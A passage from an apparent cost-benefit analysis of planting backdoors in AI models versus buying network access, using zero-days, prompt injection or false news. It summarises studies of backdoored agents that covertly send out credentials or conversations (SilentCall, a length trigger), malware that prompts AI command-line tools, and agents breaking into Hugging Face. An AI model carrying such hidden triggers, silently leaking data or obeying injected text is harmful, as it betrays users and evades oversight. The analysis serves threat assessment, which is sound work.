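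Credentials had leaked on the site before. Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reported unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored in Spaces, and in May 2026 OpenAI's agents had already found six exposed user tokens and used them to create a repository. So write access to some account can cost almost nothing. But an attacker who wants a particular popular publisher's account cannot count on that publisher being careless, and none of these incidents shows what it would cost to break in.

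### Signatures and comparison with the original

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since. It can expose a file that someone swapped in storage or, if the user knows the real publisher's key, a file from an impostor. It does not help if the attacker altered the model before the publisher signed it, or stole the publisher's key.

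The best figures on signing are for code rather than models. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits, which are recorded changes to code, and found signatures on 17.59%. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33.27% of a much smaller sample, but that includes changes made on GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. Among commits that users pushed themselves, the share was 9.65%. None of these figures shows how often anyone checks a signature. People have been signing software for longer than they have been signing models, so the share of signed models is probably no higher.

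Users often cannot check what a model was trained on. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with published training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025. If the data is unpublished, a signature on the model shows who released it, but nobody outside the developer can search the data for poison.

A company can also compare a downloaded model with the original. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher quoted by Help Net Security, says that reliable detection of edits like Lazarus requires this comparison. The comparison is easy when the two files should be identical. Compression changes nearly every weight slightly, and fine-tuning changes many of them, so in compressed or fine-tuned copies the company has to look for a few unusually large changes. To guard against a dishonest repackager, a company can more simply download the original and convert it itself.

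Even rare checks can be dangerous for an attacker who needs many victims. If each of *n* users independently has a chance *v* of comparing the file with the original, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If 50 users of an altered model each have an independent 10% chance of finding a mismatch with the original, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%. If that user reports it, the attacker may lose all his victims at once. An attacker who alters the copy on one company's own server only has to get past that company's checks.

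### Insiders and contractors

An employee who can edit a model's final weights avoids most of these barriers, because the company will sign and deliver the tampered model. If the company makes a separate version for each customer, the employee can choose exactly which customer to target. But the company's logs may show who made the edit, and a colleague who doesn't know about the backdoor may retrain the model before release.

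A contractor hired to fine-tune a company's model is in the same position as the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*. He also knows who will use the model and gets paid for the work. But he first has to win the contract, which is hard to arrange if he is targeting a particular company. An outsider could instead try to bribe an employee or contractor, but anyone he approaches may report him.

### Developers and hosts

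A model's developer has write access from the start, so no break-in is needed. A successful developer can also reach many users. Longpre and colleagues found that models from DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen accounted for about 14% of recent downloads, though this is not evidence that either has tampered with a model. A developer can use the trigger to single out victims among a model's users, or deliver a tampered version only to chosen customers, as Crypto AG did with its cipher machines. However, the developer cannot make a suspicious government adopt the model, and risks losing the whole business if exposed.

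A host, who runs a model on his own machines and sends customers only the answers, can choose victims even more precisely. He could use altered weights for one customer's requests and clean weights for everyone else's. But he would rarely need a neural backdoor, because a short ordinary program could look for the trigger in that customer's requests and replace the answer. The customer couldn't inspect either the weights or the program. A neural backdoor is worth more to a developer whose model runs on the customer's machines, because he cannot change the answers there.

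### Using a break-in to plant a backdoor

Anyone who isn't an insider, a developer or a host will usually need a conventional intrusion to change a trusted model. He steals a publisher's credentials, finds where the weights are, edits them, and waits for users to download the result. If the break-in costs *c* and gives him write access with probability *g*, then, leaving exposure aside, each attempt has an expected gain of

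g × (N × a × s × t × V − K) − c

where *K* is the cost of making and planting the backdoor, and the other terms are as before. Since *K* may now be a few hundred dollars, the result depends mostly on the break-in and on the model's users.

Breaking in costs the attacker money and also risks discovery. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion within five days of the first malicious upload. A publisher that discovers a break-in can compare its models with clean backups, and may remove a backdoor that no test would have found. If the publisher discovers the break-in with probability *y* and then restores clean weights with probability *r*, the backdoor survives with probability 1 − y × r. With *y* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.9, its chance of survival is 28%. The attacker has to include this chance in *s*, together with any losses from later training.

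An intruder with this access could instead put malware into the publisher's code, but that malware would probably not reach users who get the model through repackagers. If a backdoored coding agent runs the attacker's command, the attacker also gains access to the user's machine with the agent's permissions, and can then steal passwords and move through the network like any other intruder.

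## What conventional intrusion costs

An attacker can often buy access to a company's network for less than $1,000. A neural backdoor competes with that price whenever controlling the company's machines would serve the attacker as well as controlling its model.

### How access brokers work

Initial access brokers sell entry to compromised networks. They often package passwords stolen by *infostealers*, programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The buyer can then concentrate on what to do inside the network.

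Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers brokers' offers on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. The most common kind of access was a remote desktop login, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere. Of the privileges on offer, 42.9% were those of an ordinary user on the company's network, and 32.1% were those of a domain administrator, who controls accounts and machines across the network.

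Buyers need little skill, though some forums require a reputation or a fee. In 2024, the ransomware forum RAMP admitted people who had been active and well regarded on two other forums for at least two months. Anyone else could pay $500 to join, according to Rapid7's *Selling Ransomware Breaches* (2024).

Some brokers work directly with a gang instead of selling on forums. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in intrusions seen by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time between the first break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Brokers increasingly install the partner's malware during the break-in. Forum prices don't cover these deals, in which a broker may take a share of the ransom instead of a fee.

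### Rapid7's two averages

Rapid7, a security company, found that the average base price initial access brokers first asked was just over $2,700 in the second half of 2024, and that 39% of offers were between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Rapid7's average for the second half of 2025 was $113,275, about 42 times as high.

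The 2024 figures cover Exploit, XSS and BreachForums. For 2025, Rapid7 added RAMP and DarkForums, which supplied 429 of that year's 530 threads. The original forums showed no common trend. Asking prices on Exploit rose sixfold although the victims' claimed revenue fell, while prices on BreachForums halved although claimed revenue rose slightly. XSS had only 18 threads, too few to analyse.

DarkForums also raised the overall average. The average on RAMP was about $6,400. If every thread had a price and the three older forums averaged $10,000, the DarkForums average would have been about $260,000. That is surprisingly high for a forum where, according to Rapid7, brokers sell low- to mid-tier access. A few very high asking prices could explain it, since a single offer at $10 million would raise the average of 530 offers by nearly $19,000. Rapid7 gives no median, which such offers would affect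 much less.

Brokers' claims about the size of their victims are no more reliable. The average claimed annual revenue was $3.2 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, but brokers get these figures from their own online research and use them to justify their prices. A broker with access to only one small subsidiary could quote the whole group's revenue.

Even RAMP's more plausible average describes few sellers, because two accounts posted 78.8% of the threads that Rapid7 analysed there.

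### A check against payments

Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives much lower prices. It cites data from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, showing that the average price for access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026) gives an average of about $671 for 2025, which fits that decline.

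Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments on public blockchains, traced at least $14 million to brokers in 2025. At $113,275 each, that would have bought access to about 124 networks in a year. Rapid7 counted 530 threads in six months, and Darkweb IQ counted about 4,400 private offers in the same period. Many offers probably found no buyer, and Chainalysis expects to trace more payments, so these figures can't give an average price. But they make it very unlikely that buyers usually pay anything close to $113,275.

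Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation and a glut of stolen logins, many of limited use, but says verified access with high privileges still sells at a premium. Attackers can therefore get into an ordinary company for hundreds or a few thousand dollars, but an attacker who wants access to one particular well-defended bank may have to pay much more or find none for sale.

These companies also have something to sell. Rapid7 sells security software and monitoring. Koven (2022) told a US Senate committee that Chainalysis sells data, software and research to governments, exchanges, insurers and security companies. Their customers have more reason to pay if crime looks worse, but this doesn't obviously bias the reported price of access in one direction, since low and high prices can both sound alarming. Chapman gives a more useful warning here, that each company sees the cases its own work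 brings it, and these may not resemble anyone else's.

### Prices for unknown flaws

An attacker who cannot buy access may instead buy a working attack on a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so has not fixed. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, buys these attacks and sells them to institutional clients. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces Crowdfense's price list in a survey of lists that were public in early 2026.

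| What the attack takes over | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its user | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by its user | $5 million |
| Windows computer, with no action by its user | $1 million |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router | up to $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear router | up to $50,000 |

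These prices are offers to the people who find flaws. Crowdfense's clients presumably pay more, while a team that finds its own flaws does the work itself instead of buying them. Advertised prices are also partly marketing. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, once raised its offer for phone attacks from $200,000 to $20 million, but an offer doesn't show that anyone collected the money.

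The cheaper entries in the table matter most for a comparison with backdoors. A firewall stands between a company's network and the internet, and TrendAI notes that attackers have used a single flaw in such devices against hundreds of victims. If an attacker used a $100,000 flaw on 200 companies, the flaw would cost $500 per company, about what a broker charges. TrendAI concludes that these flaws are underpriced for the access they give, but their prices may be low simply because they are plentiful. TrendAI knows the market well but is not neutral, because it runs a programme that buys flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

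### The commonest ways in

Most intruders don't need a zero-day, because companies are slow to fix publicly known flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, and that the median time to fix one completely was 43 days.

Verizon examined more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from late 2024 to late 2025. Mandiant's figures come from its 2025 investigations, which its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) summarises. SecurityWeek reported Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials.

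| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access left by an earlier intruder | no separate figure | 10% |

*Pretexting* means deceiving somebody with an invented situation, for example by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee who has lost his phone. The categories don't match exactly, but software flaws started almost a third of breaches in two very different samples. Mandiant's last category includes access that one group sells or hands to another. This category was the most common way into ransomware victims, at 30%.

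Verizon's figures a year earlier were 20% for software flaws and 22% for stolen credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Security Point Break (2026) notes that the credentials figure fell partly because Verizon moved pretexting into its own category. Both reports may also undercount stolen passwords because, as Chapman points out, a login with the right password often leaves no evidence of how the intruder got it.

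Neither report lists tampering with a model's weights among the leading routes of intrusion, though a breach investigation might miss a backdoor.

### What follows entry

A ransomware gang that buys a login skips only the first stage of the intrusion, and gangs are becoming more ambitious in the later stages. Mandiant reports that they now also attack the systems that check employees' identities, the servers that run a company's virtual machines, and the backups. They delete the backups so that the victim has to pay or rebuild everything.

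Most ransomware victims still don't pay. Verizon found that 31% paid, with a median payment of $139,875. Chainalysis puts the share at 28% and the median at $59,556. The Chainalysis share is based on the victims that gangs list on their own websites. Some gangs repost old victims or list other gangs' victims, so the real share could be higher.

The price of access may have little effect on the break-even value for intrusion, *c* ÷ *g*. Suppose a gang pays $1,000 for access, spends another $9,000 on each attempt, mostly on labour, and encrypts half the networks it enters. With Verizon's payment rate, *g* is 0.5 × 0.31, or 0.155, so the break-even ransom is about $64,500. With Chainalysis's rate, it is about $71,400. Verizon's median ransom is comfortably above the first figure, but Chainalysis's median is below the second. A few very large ransoms would probably bring the gang's average well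 above the median. Even if access were free, the break-even ransom would fall by only 10%.

Conventional intrusion pays off quickly. Chainalysis found that ransom payments tend to rise within about 30 days of a jump in payments to access brokers. Someone who poisons a model's pretraining data may wait many months before the developer even releases the model.

In Mandiant's investigations, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that spies install on network devices that can't run standard security software, the average was 393 days. By then, companies that delete their logs after 90 days have no record of how the intruder got in. An intruder can therefore stay hidden for a year without a backdoor in a model, but this takes specialised malware and people who can use it carefully.

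### AI and the price of an attack

Much of that labour is getting cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with initial access, so the test covers roughly the work left to someone who has bought access from a broker. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent's goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. This requires 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software operates, and the agent can use up to 100 million tokens.

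The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack. The best open-weight models were about seven months behind on this kind of test. That delay matters because the company behind a closed model can refuse requests and suspend accounts, but nobody can do either to a criminal running an open-weight model on his own machines.

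Attempts are cheap. On a separate set of hacking tasks, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A run on the simulated network may cost more, but even at $600, ten times that maximum, it would cost less than a third of the $2,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at an assumed $100 an hour.

Higher success rates cost disproportionately more, however. AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

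success rate ≈ α + β × log₂(tokens)

Here α is the starting level, and β is the gain from each doubling of the budget. If β were ten percentage points, going from 40% to 70% would take eight times as many tokens. *Beyond Success Rate (2026)* therefore argues for judging attacking and defending agents at a fixed cost, since the best score from a very large budget is a poor guide to everyday use.

A real network would also be harder to attack. AISI's simulation has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alert. The agent can therefore try a hundred passwords or scan every machine, while on a defended network the first few attempts might get it locked out. In terms of the formula, the test shows *c* falling, but it overstates *g* and doesn't measure the risk of exposure.

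OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that AI agents can carry out a long intrusion against a real company. One incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

Most evidence about criminals' own use of AI is older. In Verizon's data, the median attacker who used AI sought help with 15 documented techniques. Most of the malware and tools that attackers built with AI's help did what plenty of existing malware already did, and fewer than 2.5% of cases involved uncommon techniques. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. But TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) notes that, during the period Verizon covered, researchers documented the first state-sponsored attack carried out by an AI.

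A leaked workstation shows how one attacker, probably aligned with China according to TrendAI, used AI services to translate code between programming languages, review it and answer questions. These uses save a skilled person time and may make old malware harder to recognise. They don't require an AI that can attack a network on its own.

Cheaper labour reduces one of the backdoor's main advantages, which is reach. Suppose an attacker wants to get into 200 hospitals and pays $500 for access to each and $600 for an agent to do the rest. He spends $220,000, much less than experts would have cost, but he still has to make 200 separate break-ins. If each has an independent 1% chance of exposing him, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. A backdoor in a model that all 200 hospitals already use would need only one break-in, at the model's supplier.

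AI also makes backdoors easier to build, as its role in finding Lazarus showed, but this saves the attacker less because building one was already cheap. If breaking into a model's publisher became cheaper, the attacker would save more, but a backdoor would still have to be worth more to them than other uses of that access.

### Malware in model files as a substitute

An attacker who gets a company to load his model doesn't need to train a backdoor into it if he can put ordinary malware in the file. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository, for example, needed only a password stealer.

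If the attacker uses the same repository for either method, the number of possible victims and the chance of adoption are about the same, so the choice depends on *s*, *t* and *V*. For malware, *t* is close to one, because loading the file is enough to trigger it. The best agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested worked on only about half of single attempts, even when its trigger was present.

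Suppose a backdoor has a 90% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of a useful trigger, so s × t is 0.45. If both methods give control of the same machine, malware is the better choice unless scanners and safer file formats stop it at more than 55% of the companies that adopt the model.

Unlike a backdoor, malware in a model file cannot survive conversion to a format that holds only numbers or hide the condition that activates it. Its effects are also hard to pass off as a model's ordinary mistakes. Malware could alter a cancer diagnosis on its way to the doctor, but investigators who ran the same scan through a clean copy of the software would see a different result and look for the cause. Every copy of a backdoored model would give the same wrong diagnosis, which would look like a weakness in the model.

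### Prompt injection as a substitute

*Prompt injection* requires no change to the model. A language model receives its user's request and any outside material, such as a web page or an email, as one stream of text, and it doesn't always distinguish instructions from material it is only supposed to read. An attacker can hide an instruction in the outside material, though the model may not follow it. If a company's agent reads incoming email, the attacker may only need to send it an email.

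Kutscher reports that Mandiant now uses prompt injection when clients hire it to attack their systems. Criminals have also started sending instructions to their victims' AI tools. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords, checks whether an infected computer has an AI command-line tool and, if so, uses prepared prompts to make the tool search for configuration files. This isn't quite prompt injection, because the malware is already on the machine and prompts the tool directly. But the attackers got a useful agent without changing its weights. According to Mandiant, the program targeted access tokens for code-sharing services. Such tokens could give the attackers write access to other people's software.

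Injection's success depends heavily on the model's instructions and defences. Dai and colleagues cite planted-document attacks in which telling the language model to check what it read cut the success rate by almost three-quarters, although those documents contained false information and not necessarily commands. An agent that asks its user before running any command would be even harder to exploit.

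A low success rate may be enough because each attempt costs so little. Suppose an attacker wants one company's agent to run a command, and an instruction injected by email works once in 100 tries. If he instead puts a backdoor in a popular model that the company has a one in 290 chance of downloading, and the trigger works 90% of the time, his overall chance is about 0.3%. That is less than a third of his chance from a single email, and he has to tamper with a popular model first. If he also has to email the trigger, he may as well email the instruction instead.

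If the attacker already knows that the company uses the model he can alter, his backdoor has a 90% chance of success. An injection that works once in 100 tries would need about 230 independent attempts to match that chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a company that notices one suspicious email will probably block the others.

Prompt injection exposes its payload, because the instruction has to be in the text that the model reads, where a filter can block it and an investigator can find it afterwards. A backdoor needs only its trigger in that text. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase, and the behaviour it sets off is stored in the weights. A developer can also train a new version of a model to ignore a known kind of injection without having seen the attacker's particular message, but usually can't deliberately remove a backdoor unless somebody suspects that it exists.

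Prompt injection also fails if no outside text reaches the model. If an agent works only on a bank's internal files, an outsider has no place to insert an instruction. But a backdoor planted before the bank obtained the model could still activate without the attacker sending anything, if its trigger is one of the bank's own folder names.

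## What a triggered backdoor pays

Even if a bank's own folder name activates the backdoor, the attacker may get nothing from it. The bank has to use the model for something that matters, and the trigger has to reach the model. A person or program then has to act on the output without checking it, and the attacker has to be able to collect.

### From trigger to gain

In the formula for expected gain, *t* covers both the trigger arriving and the resulting action going unchecked. *V* depends on what the model is used for and what the attacker can collect. If either *t* or *V* is zero, so is the gain. Gu and colleagues' detector mislabelled a real stop sign, but the mistake was worth nothing because no car was relying on the detector.

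A saboteur benefits directly from triggering a backdoor, since the damage is what he wants. Profiting is harder for an attacker who wants money, because a victim's loss is not automatically the attacker's gain. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that makes a model reason for much longer than it needs to while still answering correctly. The attacker publishes the model, waits for a company to build a service on it, and sends the service questions that contain a trigger word. Repeating the word makes the reasoning longer. On one set of mathematics problems, two repetitions produced an average of 871 tokens, compared with 226 from a model without the backdoor.

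At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the extra 645 tokens would cost the company about two-thirds of a cent. The attacker would have to send around 1.5 million questions to cost the company $10,000, and none of that money would go to him. He would profit only if he competed with the company or could make it pay him to stop.

A wrong classification is worth as much to the attacker as the decision that follows from it. The same kind of network might sort news articles by topic or approve payments, and only the second is worth attacking for money. A backdoored agent gives the attacker more freedom, because he can use it to look for something valuable and doesn't need the victim to be making a valuable decision when the trigger appears.

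### What the agent may do

An attacker who triggers a backdoored agent gets only the agent's permissions. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge rated 98.5% of the commands produced by the file-path trigger as ones that would download and run the attacker's script. If the agent works in an isolated environment with no internet connection, even a correct command can't download the script. If it runs under a developer's own account, the script can read whatever that developer can read, including saved passwords and access tokens.

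An agent doesn't need a command line to be useful to an attacker. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent retrieve stored data about a user and send it out in what looks like an ordinary request for documents. The attacker controls the documents that come back and can use them to steer the conversation and obtain more information over several turns. The payload needs permission to read the stored data and, unless the attacker can read the agent's replies, permission to contact an outside server.

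Stolen passwords are easier to sell than most stolen conversations. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an attack called SilentCall, in which other researchers trained agents to behave properly until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents made the tool call the user wanted and added another that sent out credentials. They added the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their replies. A program that monitors tool calls could still catch the extra call.

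Even a command on a company machine may be worth no more than a broker would charge for the same access. Suppose a ransomware gang could make $50,000 from a network, and a broker sells entry to it for $439, the average price in early 2026. A backdoor into that network saves the gang $439. An attacker who had spent $500,000 getting a model adopted would need about 1,140 such victims to break even. The backdoor is worth much more where nobody is selling access, or where the agent has privileges that brokers rarely offer.

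The owner can also require a person to confirm each action. This works well when the action is out of place, such as an email to a stranger during a conversation about invoices. It probably works less well for the setup requests in Hu and colleagues' tests, where the command looks natural. A developer who approves fifty commands a day may also not read every one.

### A trigger made of length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model processes its input tokens together, so it needs extra information about their order. That information also reflects the input's length, and a model can learn to behave differently above a certain length. To check that the model had learned this, the researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, below the trigger length of 90, and left the words unchanged. When they tripled the spacing between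 the tokens' position numbers, the backdoor activated every time.

The attacker in this study can add examples to the fine-tuning data but cannot control the training itself. With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack worked 91% of the time on average. However, the payload in this test was a wrong topic for a news article, which nobody would pay for.

Wen and colleagues also tested two payloads with some commercial value. The first made the model reveal its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives it. They set the trigger at 64 tokens. The model revealed the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in every test from 67 tokens upwards, even though it had never seen those prompts in training. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, system prompts often contain business logic and references to internal systems. A competitor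 might want them, but anyone who can send questions to the service may be able to get them by prompt injection at much lower cost.

The second payload leaked the user's conversation to the attacker by making the model produce a call to an email tool, with an outside address and the conversation as the message, once the conversation grew long enough. The model did this correctly in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those above 700 (about 500 words of English). The last figure comes from 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how often the email included the rest.

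The paper presents this as a proof of concept. It does not assume that a program would carry out every tool call, and it notes that the attack becomes less direct if a person has to confirm the call. The attack's reliability also depends on the model and the format of the tool calls.

If we assume that one in ten companies using the model gives it an email tool, and that half of those let it send messages without confirmation, the attacker would receive only about 4% of all long conversations. Most would be worthless, and he would have to sort through them to find the few that contain a password or a trade secret.

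Wen and colleagues tested whether the system-prompt payload survives further fine-tuning by training the backdoored model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. They did not repeat the test with the more valuable email payload, so how well it would survive is unknown.

An attacker doesn't have to deliver a length trigger, just as he doesn't have to deliver the ordinary file path in Hu and colleagues' study, whereas he would have to deliver a rare string. However, he can't choose the victim. Every company with long conversations and an email tool would start sending messages to the same address, and only one administrator has to notice. Wen and colleagues could make the backdoor more selective by requiring both a certain length and a marker word at the start of the input, but then someone has to insert the word.

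### Fraud screening and the audit rate

The attacker's payoff is easiest to measure when the model's decision directly releases money. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked "Should this transaction be sent for fraud review?" The attacker can put a trigger in the text that the model reads, but he can't change the question or the possible answers. He also trains the model to answer other tasks correctly when the trigger is present, so that the trigger affects only the fraud decision. If the trigger is a meaning rather than an exact phrase, honest customers and other criminals may set it off by accident.

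Consider again the criminal whose payments pass a bank's filter when the reference line contains a certain phrase. His gain is the amount of each payment times the number that the bank approves before it discovers what is happening. Suppose it discovers the backdoor after it has found *j* fraudulent payments with the same phrase, and auditors check a random share *d* of approved payments. If the backdoor never fails, then on average

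gain = m × j ÷ d

where *m* is the amount of each payment. With payments of $500, five finds and an audit rate of 1%, the bank approves 500 payments and loses $250,000. Doubling the audit rate halves the loss.

A backdoor that sometimes fails gives the criminal a second problem. When it fails, the filter sends the payment for review, and the reviewer sees a fraud with the phrase in it. If the backdoor works on a share *w* of attempts, each attempt has a chance of 1 − w + w × d of producing a find, so the average gain becomes

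gain = m × j × w ÷ (1 − w + w × d)

The table uses the same $500 payments and five finds, and assumes that reviewers and auditors recognise every fraud they see.

| Audit rate | Backdoor never fails | Works 99% of the time | Works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,500,000 | $225,000 | $22,300 |
| 1% | $250,000 | $124,000 | $20,600 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $41,600 | $15,500 |

With an attack success rate of 90%, which sounds impressive in a research paper, the gain here stays below $25,000 even if the bank hardly audits anything. The audit rate is the main limit on the gain only when the backdoor works almost every time.

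A conventional intruder who exempts his accounts from the filter doesn't have this problem, because the exemption works every time. The first column therefore applies to him, and at an audit rate of 1% he makes about twice as much as a criminal whose backdoor works 99% of the time. But anyone who reads the filter's settings can find the exemption.

Larger payments may not help either criminal. If the bank audits payments in proportion to their size, a $5,000 payment has a 10% chance of being audited, compared with 1% for a $500 payment. With a perfect backdoor, the expected gain is $250,000 in both cases.

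Sending payments faster helps the criminal more, because audits take time. If audit results come back after a week and the criminal sends 20 payments a day, the bank approves another 140 before it can react, which adds $70,000. But a sudden run of payments may set off checks unrelated to the model.

All these figures are amounts that leave the bank. The criminal receives less because he needs accounts to take the money in and people to move it on, who will want a share, and because the bank may reverse the most recent payments.

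### Loans and malware detection

A fraudulent loan might bring in $20,000, compared with $500 for a fraudulent payment. Lenders typically hold applications as tables, with one row per applicant, and *CatBack* (2025) is one of the studies of backdoors in models that use this kind of data. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), an insurance case study, used 20 new records to check whether a model had learned a general pattern or only the poisoned examples. A loan fraudster needs the model to have learned the general pattern, because he has to change the name, address and income on each application.

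The trigger also has to be in a field that the applicant fills in, such as his job title, rather than one the lender gets from somebody else, such as his credit history. Lenders usually verify identities too, so each loan needs a convincing false borrower. The fraudster does get more time, because a loan doesn't look bad until the first missed instalment, perhaps a month later, and even then it looks like an ordinary default. A backdoor in a lending model would therefore be useful mainly to a criminal who already has a large supply of stolen identities.

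Backdooring a malware or intrusion detector brings in no money by itself. The attacker still has to carry out the intrusion, so the backdoor is worth only the improvement in his chances. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the example of an intrusion detector that rates all traffic with a certain port number, which indicates the program the traffic is for, as harmless. Suppose a backdoor raises a ransomware gang's chance of encrypting a network from 50% to 60%. If 31% of victims pay and the median ransom is $139,875, as in Verizon's data, the backdoor is worth about $4,300 per attempt.

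A backdoor in a malware detector could earn a criminal gang a lot if thousands of companies use the same detector. But the gang would pay for the backdoor only if a cheap packer no longer got its malware through.

### False news for trading agents

Some brokers now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested what an attacker could do to such an agent without changing its model. Their simple agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to read prices and news about 15 American stocks and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker could only post text where the agent collects news.

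Over thousands of test decisions, false news changed what the agent did 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injection. The agent's instructions told it to treat news as evidence, so a false report didn't need to override them. Two stories of about 30 words worked on all 15 stocks in every run. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. When the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story, it completely stopped working.

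Wang and Saxena tried five of their best attacks on a stronger model, GPT-5, and it changed its decision 45% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. These aren't the newest models, but the researchers argue that people who trade on fast news will choose cheap, quick ones.

The 62% includes every changed decision, even those the attacker didn't want. In a separate test with stories about particular kinds of events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the intended direction.

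Writing a story with a language model cost less than a cent. In a simulation with past prices, each story that succeeded in pushing the agent to buy led to orders worth about $16,000, roughly 80% of the $20,000 the agent could spend. The attacker doesn't receive that money and can profit only by buying the stock first and selling it after the agents have pushed the price up, which takes capital, a brokerage account and fast execution. Wang and Saxena's attacker had none of these. Wang and Saxena did not measure the profit for an attacker who did, but they roughly estimate it at $10 per agent for a thinly traded stock. At that rate, making $10,000 would require 1,000 agents to react to the same story.

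Controlling what the agent bought did not determine who made money, because that also depended on how stock prices moved. Over two months, a steady campaign of false good news left the victim's $10,000 account $1,309 better off on average than it would have been without the attack, mostly because one stock did very well.

### When a backdoor beats a false headline

A backdoor in a trading model wouldn't solve the problem of collecting. The attacker would still need capital, an account and enough agents to move a price. It would therefore pay more than false news only if it moved more agents. Let *u* be the share of agents that run the tampered model, *b* the chance that the trigger changes an agent's trade, and *i* the chance that a false story does. The backdoor moves more agents only if

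u × b > i

With *i* at 62%, even a perfect backdoor would have to be in more than 62% of the agents that read the news to do better than false stories. It could at best match the two stories that always worked. Wang and Saxena's best stories, mixed into a feed as ordinary headlines, also changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46–72% of trials. The attacker pays a cent for each story and doesn't have to get anyone to adopt a backdoored model.

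Better checking could make a backdoor more attractive than false news. Wang and Saxena also tested a system in which three analyst agents assess a stock separately, another agent combines their views, and a trading agent then decides. False news succeeded 9% of the time against this system, compared with 75% against a single agent. A backdoor that always worked would then do better than false news if it were in just over 9% of the agents. But it would have to be in the model that makes the final decision, and the trigger would have to remain in the analysts' summaries. The summaries might keep a date or a company's name but would probably drop a string of odd punctuation.

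If an agent reads only official filings signed by each company, an outsider can't post anything that it will see. But if he had altered the model beforehand, he could use a trigger that occurs naturally in those filings, such as the date of an earnings report, and buy or sell the stock in advance.

False news is also hard to use twice. If a post falsely claims that the police have arrested a company's chief executive, the company can deny it within hours, and nobody will believe the same story next week. The post is public, regulators already treat such posts as market manipulation, and an attacker who trades on it through a broker leaves a record that connects him with the lie. A backdoor's trigger can be a true and boring sentence that he repeats many times. If he wants to influence one fund's trades for a year, and that fund checks its news against independent sources, a backdoor might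 be worth its much higher cost.

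## How long a backdoor stays hidden and working

An attacker who wants to influence a fund's trades for a year needs a backdoor that lasts a year. The fund may replace or retrain the model for ordinary reasons, or somebody may find the backdoor. Suppose that each month brings a 5% chance that the owner replaces the model and a 2% chance that somebody finds the backdoor, all independent. The chance that the backdoor still works after two years is

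(0.95 × 0.98)²⁴ ≈ 18%

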